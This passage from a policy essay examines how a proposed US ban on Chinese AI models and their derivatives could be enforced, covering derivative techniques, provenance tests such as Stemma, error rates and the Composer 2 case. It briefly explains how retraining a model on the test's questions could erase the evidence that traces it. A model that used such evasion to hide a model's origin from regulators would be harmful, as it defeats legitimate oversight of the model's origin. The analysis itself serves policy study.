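An inspector cannot do that with a model on a private computer. Outsiders may be unable to detect anything after the download, and Hugging Face might know only the internet address it went to. Investigators could look for buyers of servers large enough to run K3, but those servers have many lawful uses. A small derivative could run on a laptop, so there would be no server purchase to trace.

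A company's own records are more useful. TechRepublic advises businesses to record the source, version, licence, file hashes, hosting location and owner of each model they use. An investigator would ask for that list first, so a company that expected a ban might prefer not to keep one.

Employees can also report their employers. If a government contractor falsely certifies that its product contains no barred model, the False Claims Act lets the government recover three times its loss. A whistleblower can receive up to 30% of what the government recovers. Their reports could expose a model that runs entirely offline, but only at companies that do business with the government.

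### How a model stops being the same file

Once investigators have a suspect model, they have to establish where it came from. The four common ways of making a derivative leave different amounts of evidence.

- **Quantisation** rounds the weights. A weight of 0.2371 might become 0.25. Almost every number can change while the model's answers stay nearly the same.
- **Fine-tuning** usually changes the weights only slightly. Developers often save the adjustments in a separate file called an adapter. An adapter for K3 contains none of Moonshot's weights, but it is useless without them.
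- **Merging** can produce numbers that appear in neither parent. If the same weight is 0.24 in one and 0.10 in the other, an equal merge gives 0.17.
- **Distillation** need not carry over any of the original's weights, so comparing the two sets of numbers may reveal nothing.

American laboratories detect distillation by looking for suspicious accounts on their own services. Uren (2026), in *Chipping Away at Chinese AI Risks*, notes that they tend to complain about it after the fact. He supports a bill that would let them share warnings without breaking competition law. Neither account monitoring nor shared warnings would help with distillation from K3, because anyone with a copy of the model can generate as many answers as they like without opening an account.

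A 2024 case shows how a developer can prove that its model was copied. Three students in California released Llama3-V, a model that answers questions about images, as their own work. Engineers at the Chinese company ModelBest noticed that Llama3-V could read ancient characters on a collection of bamboo strips at Tsinghua University. ModelBest had trained its own model on private scans of those strips, and Llama3-V made the same mistakes as that model. The two models' weights were also very similar. The students apologised and withdrew Llama3-V. ModelBest could prove its case because it knew what was in its training data, but an American agency investigating a copy of Kimi would not know what Kimi was trained on.

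### The definition in section 1651

The Senate Armed Services Committee's defence bill for 2027 defines derived models in a way that does not depend on any one kind of evidence. Section 1651, in Bill Sponsor's *Senate Bill 4784* (2026), covers a model whose weights, parameters or training outputs come "in whole or in material part" from another model. It lists fine-tuning, quantisation, distillation and merging, and adds "any other adaptation technique".

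The section would amend section 1532 of the previous year's defence act, which bars DeepSeek's models from Pentagon systems and from contractors' work for the Pentagon. WilmerHale's *What the NDAA Means for AI and Cybersecurity* (2025) explains that the defence secretary can waive the ban case by case for purposes such as research, testing and counterterrorism. The existing law also covers "successor" AI from DeepSeek and its affiliates, but Freshfields warns that the term's scope is unclear.

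Section 1651 would add ten developers (Baidu, Zhipu, Moonshot, 01.AI, MiniMax, Alibaba, Tencent, Huawei, ByteDance and Xiaomi) and cover derivatives of any listed developer's AI. The drafting looks hurried. One entry refers to "the Chinese company Mistral-rival Minimax", which reads like a phrase from a news article.

The bill does not define "material part". A compressed copy of Kimi would clearly qualify. A new American model with 1% of its training data drawn from Qwen's answers might not, and its developer might be unaware of those answers if they came from ordinary web pages.

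The bill would also treat some American companies much like Chinese ones. Anyone who "produces or provides" a derivative of a Chinese company's model would become a "covered artificial intelligence company". Read literally, that includes Nvidia, which produced a compressed GLM-5.2, and Hugging Face, which offers Qwen derivatives. The consequences are less clear. The current law only tells the defence secretary to consider issuing guidance, while the bill would require the guidance to be issued. AGORA's summary of section 1532 ties exclusions to findings of national security risk, so Nvidia's other models would not necessarily be barred.

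The next section of the bill, 1652, addresses detection by requiring contractors to declare what they use. Before winning or renewing a contract for anything that uses AI, a contractor would have to submit a list of its models, including each one's supplier, origin and "lineage", and be able to supply an updated list within 48 hours. This would work well if the contractor and its suppliers were honest. Otherwise, the main effect would be to create a written statement that a prosecutor could later prove false.

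Neither section is law. The committee sent the bill to the full Senate on June 15, 2026, and Senate Democrats blocked it in July because they opposed the war in Iran. The House passed its own version by 216 votes to 212 on July 22 (Lee, 2026, *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill*). In mid-October, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) still compared the House text with the Senate committee's. On November 17, *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA*, by former congressman Tiahrt (2026), urged Congress to finish the bill. The two chambers could still change section 1651 or drop it.

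### Tracing a model's ancestry

Researchers are developing tests that could support such a definition. Some require the suspect model's weights, which a court could order a company to hand over. Others require only the model's answers to questions, so an inspector could use them on a hosted product.

Zhang, Safronov and Martin (2026), in *Stemma*, use a method that resembles the bamboo-strip evidence. They give the original model multiple-choice questions from a public exam and keep 40 that it gets wrong. For each one, the model must confidently choose the same wrong answer when they reorder the options, and an unrelated model must rarely make the same mistake. They then ask the suspect model the 40 questions and count how often it repeats the original's answers.

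The researchers tested Stemma on 770 pairs of models, of which 98 were related. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of unrelated pairs, it identified 86 of the related pairs (87.8%), while four older methods identified between 7% and 19%. Much of that gap came from the format of the questions. When the researchers used the same plain format for both models, the best older method identified 81.6% and Stemma 89.8%.

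The 87.8% rate combines all the related models, including quantised, fine-tuned, merged and distilled versions, so the rate for the most heavily altered ones could be lower. The largest model had 14 billion weights, one two-hundredth as many as K3. A stronger model also gets fewer exam questions wrong, which could leave testers with too few useful mistakes unless they find harder questions.

The researchers assumed that nobody was trying to evade their test, Stemma. They acknowledge that someone could retrain a model on the kind of questions Stemma uses. Because the test depends on wrong answers, teaching a model the right ones would probably remove much of the evidence, and would look like an ordinary improvement. Keeping the questions private would make this harder.

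*Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) describes a test based on the order in which the original model saw its training text. Models tend to remember later text slightly better, and traces of this order can survive fine-tuning. The test gives a p-value, the probability of so close a match if the models were unrelated. One model on Hugging Face did not match the training order its label implied but matched a different one with a p-value of about 10^-60, so its label was probably wrong. The evidence can be very strong, but the test needs the original developer's training records. Moonshot could therefore use it to enforce its licence, while the Commerce Department probably could not use it to enforce a ban on Moonshot.

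Merged models are a further problem because they have more than one parent. *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026) criticises earlier tests because they look for a single parent and don't guarantee a limit on false accusations. It proposes a method that returns a set of likely ancestors, designed to include all the true ones with a chosen level of confidence.

The table shows what each kind of evidence would probably reveal about a suspect model.

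| What someone did to the original | File hash | Comparing the weights | Asking test questions | Section 1651 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Renamed the files | Match | Identical | Strong match | Covered, as the original |
| Divided the weights into different files | No match | Identical | Strong match | Covered, as the original |
| Quantised it | No match | Very close | Usually a match | Covered |
| Fine-tuned it | No match | Usually close | Usually a match | Covered |
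| Merged it with another model | No match | Some resemblance to each parent | Less certain | Covered if the contribution is material |
| Distilled it into a new model | No match | Usually none | Less certain | Covered if the contribution is material |

Even a good test makes many mistakes when officials use it widely. If an agency used Stemma to test 1,000 products, 50 of which came from K3, and Stemma were as accurate as it was in the experiment, the agency would find about 44 of the 50 and wrongly accuse about 10 of the other 950 (1%). Nearly one accusation in five would be false.

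Section 1651 would bar twelve developers, counting DeepSeek and its parent. If the agency tested each product against one model from each, with independent errors, the chance of wrongly accusing an innocent product would be

1 − 0.99^12 = 11.4%.

That is about 108 innocent products out of 950, more than twice as many as the K3 derivatives it found. In practice the agency would need to test against several models from each developer, which would cause more errors. Zhang and colleagues warn against using their scores as the sole basis for enforcement, but a match could still justify demanding a company's training records.

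### From Kimi to Composer 2

Anysphere's Composer 2 shows how officials might trace a derivative. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K2.5 in January 2026. Anysphere trained the model further for programming and released the result in March as Composer 2, inside its Cursor editor. The announcement did not mention Kimi.

A user then noticed an internal model name in Cursor's network traffic that referred to Kimi K2.5. Lee Robinson of Anysphere confirmed that the company had started from an open model. He estimated that about a quarter of the computing behind Composer 2 had gone into the original model and the rest into Anysphere's own training. Moonshot said the use was authorised through a commercial arrangement with Fireworks AI, and an Anysphere founder admitted that the company should have named Kimi from the start.

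The public learned of the connection through a careless label and Anysphere's quick admission, without a hash or a statistical test. Anysphere risked little by admitting it because using Kimi was legal. Under a ban, the company would have checked its labels more carefully and would have had a strong reason to say nothing.

By Robinson's estimate, Anysphere put about three times as much computing into the model as Moonshot had. The 2025 export rule, which limited how much further training a private derivative could receive without a licence, would have treated that as a major change. Section 1651 has no measure of further training. Composer 2 was developed from Kimi's weights, so it would almost certainly count as a derivative, and Anysphere would become a covered company.

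Military customers are the last link in the chain. Cotton (2026) wrote a letter about defence contractors that use Cursor, but he did not name them or show that they had used Composer 2 for Pentagon work. Cursor also offers American models, so a contractor could keep using Cursor with Composer turned off. To check whether a contractor had used Composer, the Pentagon would need Cursor's usage records, which should show which model each customer chose.

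Section 1651 covers AI models, so it would not reach code that Composer 2 has already written if the finished program contains no model. The Homeland Security order against DeepSeek might reach programs that contain no model. Tracing code written by Composer 2 would be close to impossible without the usage records, because nothing in an ordinary line of code reliably identifies the model that wrote it.

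### Compliance without detection

Many companies comply with restrictions, or go further than the law requires, even though they are unlikely to be caught. Within days of DeepSeek's rise in January 2025, security firms reported that hundreds of companies were blocking its service. In May, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told senators that the company did not let its employees use the DeepSeek app. But Microsoft was then selling access to DeepSeek's R1 on its own cloud. It objected to the Chinese service, so this is weak evidence that companies would give up the weights without an order.

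A clear ban would probably affect businesses more than these voluntary decisions suggest. A company that wants to sell itself, borrow money or win government contracts has to answer lawyers' questions about its software. The Atlantic Council cites a Y Combinator survey in which nearly half of responding start-up founders used open-weight models in their products. Those who use Chinese models would have to replace them, hide them or move the work abroad. The founders' letter warned that foreign competitors would keep their access, but the signatories had an interest in the outcome. The survey did not measure how many founders would leave.

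Individual users are more likely to look for another source. In 2025 Civitai, a website for sharing image models, removed models that imitated real people after pressure from payment companies. The news site 404 Media reported that volunteers saved copies and uploaded more than 5,000 of them to Hugging Face.

Blocking a whole repository has not worked well either. China has blocked Hugging Face since 2023, yet Chinese developers still get models through ModelScope, a Chinese repository, and unofficial mirrors of Hugging Face. The United States has no national firewall, so Americans could reach ModelScope more easily than people in China can reach Hugging Face.

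People also find ways around bans on hosted services. When Italy's data protection authority made ChatGPT unavailable there in spring 2023, the economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky found that the output of programmers in Italy on GitHub fell by about half for the first two working days and then recovered. Use of tools for bypassing internet blocks rose at the same time.

These workarounds favour people with skill or a strong motive. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, models this problem for developers who withhold a powerful model. In his baseline, sophisticated attackers find an adequate substitute at a rate of 0.95 a year and ordinary defenders at 0.70. The chance of having one within a year is then

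1 − e^(−0.95) = 61% for the attackers and 1 − e^(−0.70) = 50% for the defenders.

He chose these rates for illustration, and small changes in his assumptions can make either withholding or publishing the better policy. A ban imposed after publication would be at a disadvantage, because attackers could already have the file. It could still stop casual misuse by people who would not bother to look for a mirror copy. Hospitals, software companies and security teams would be most likely to obey.
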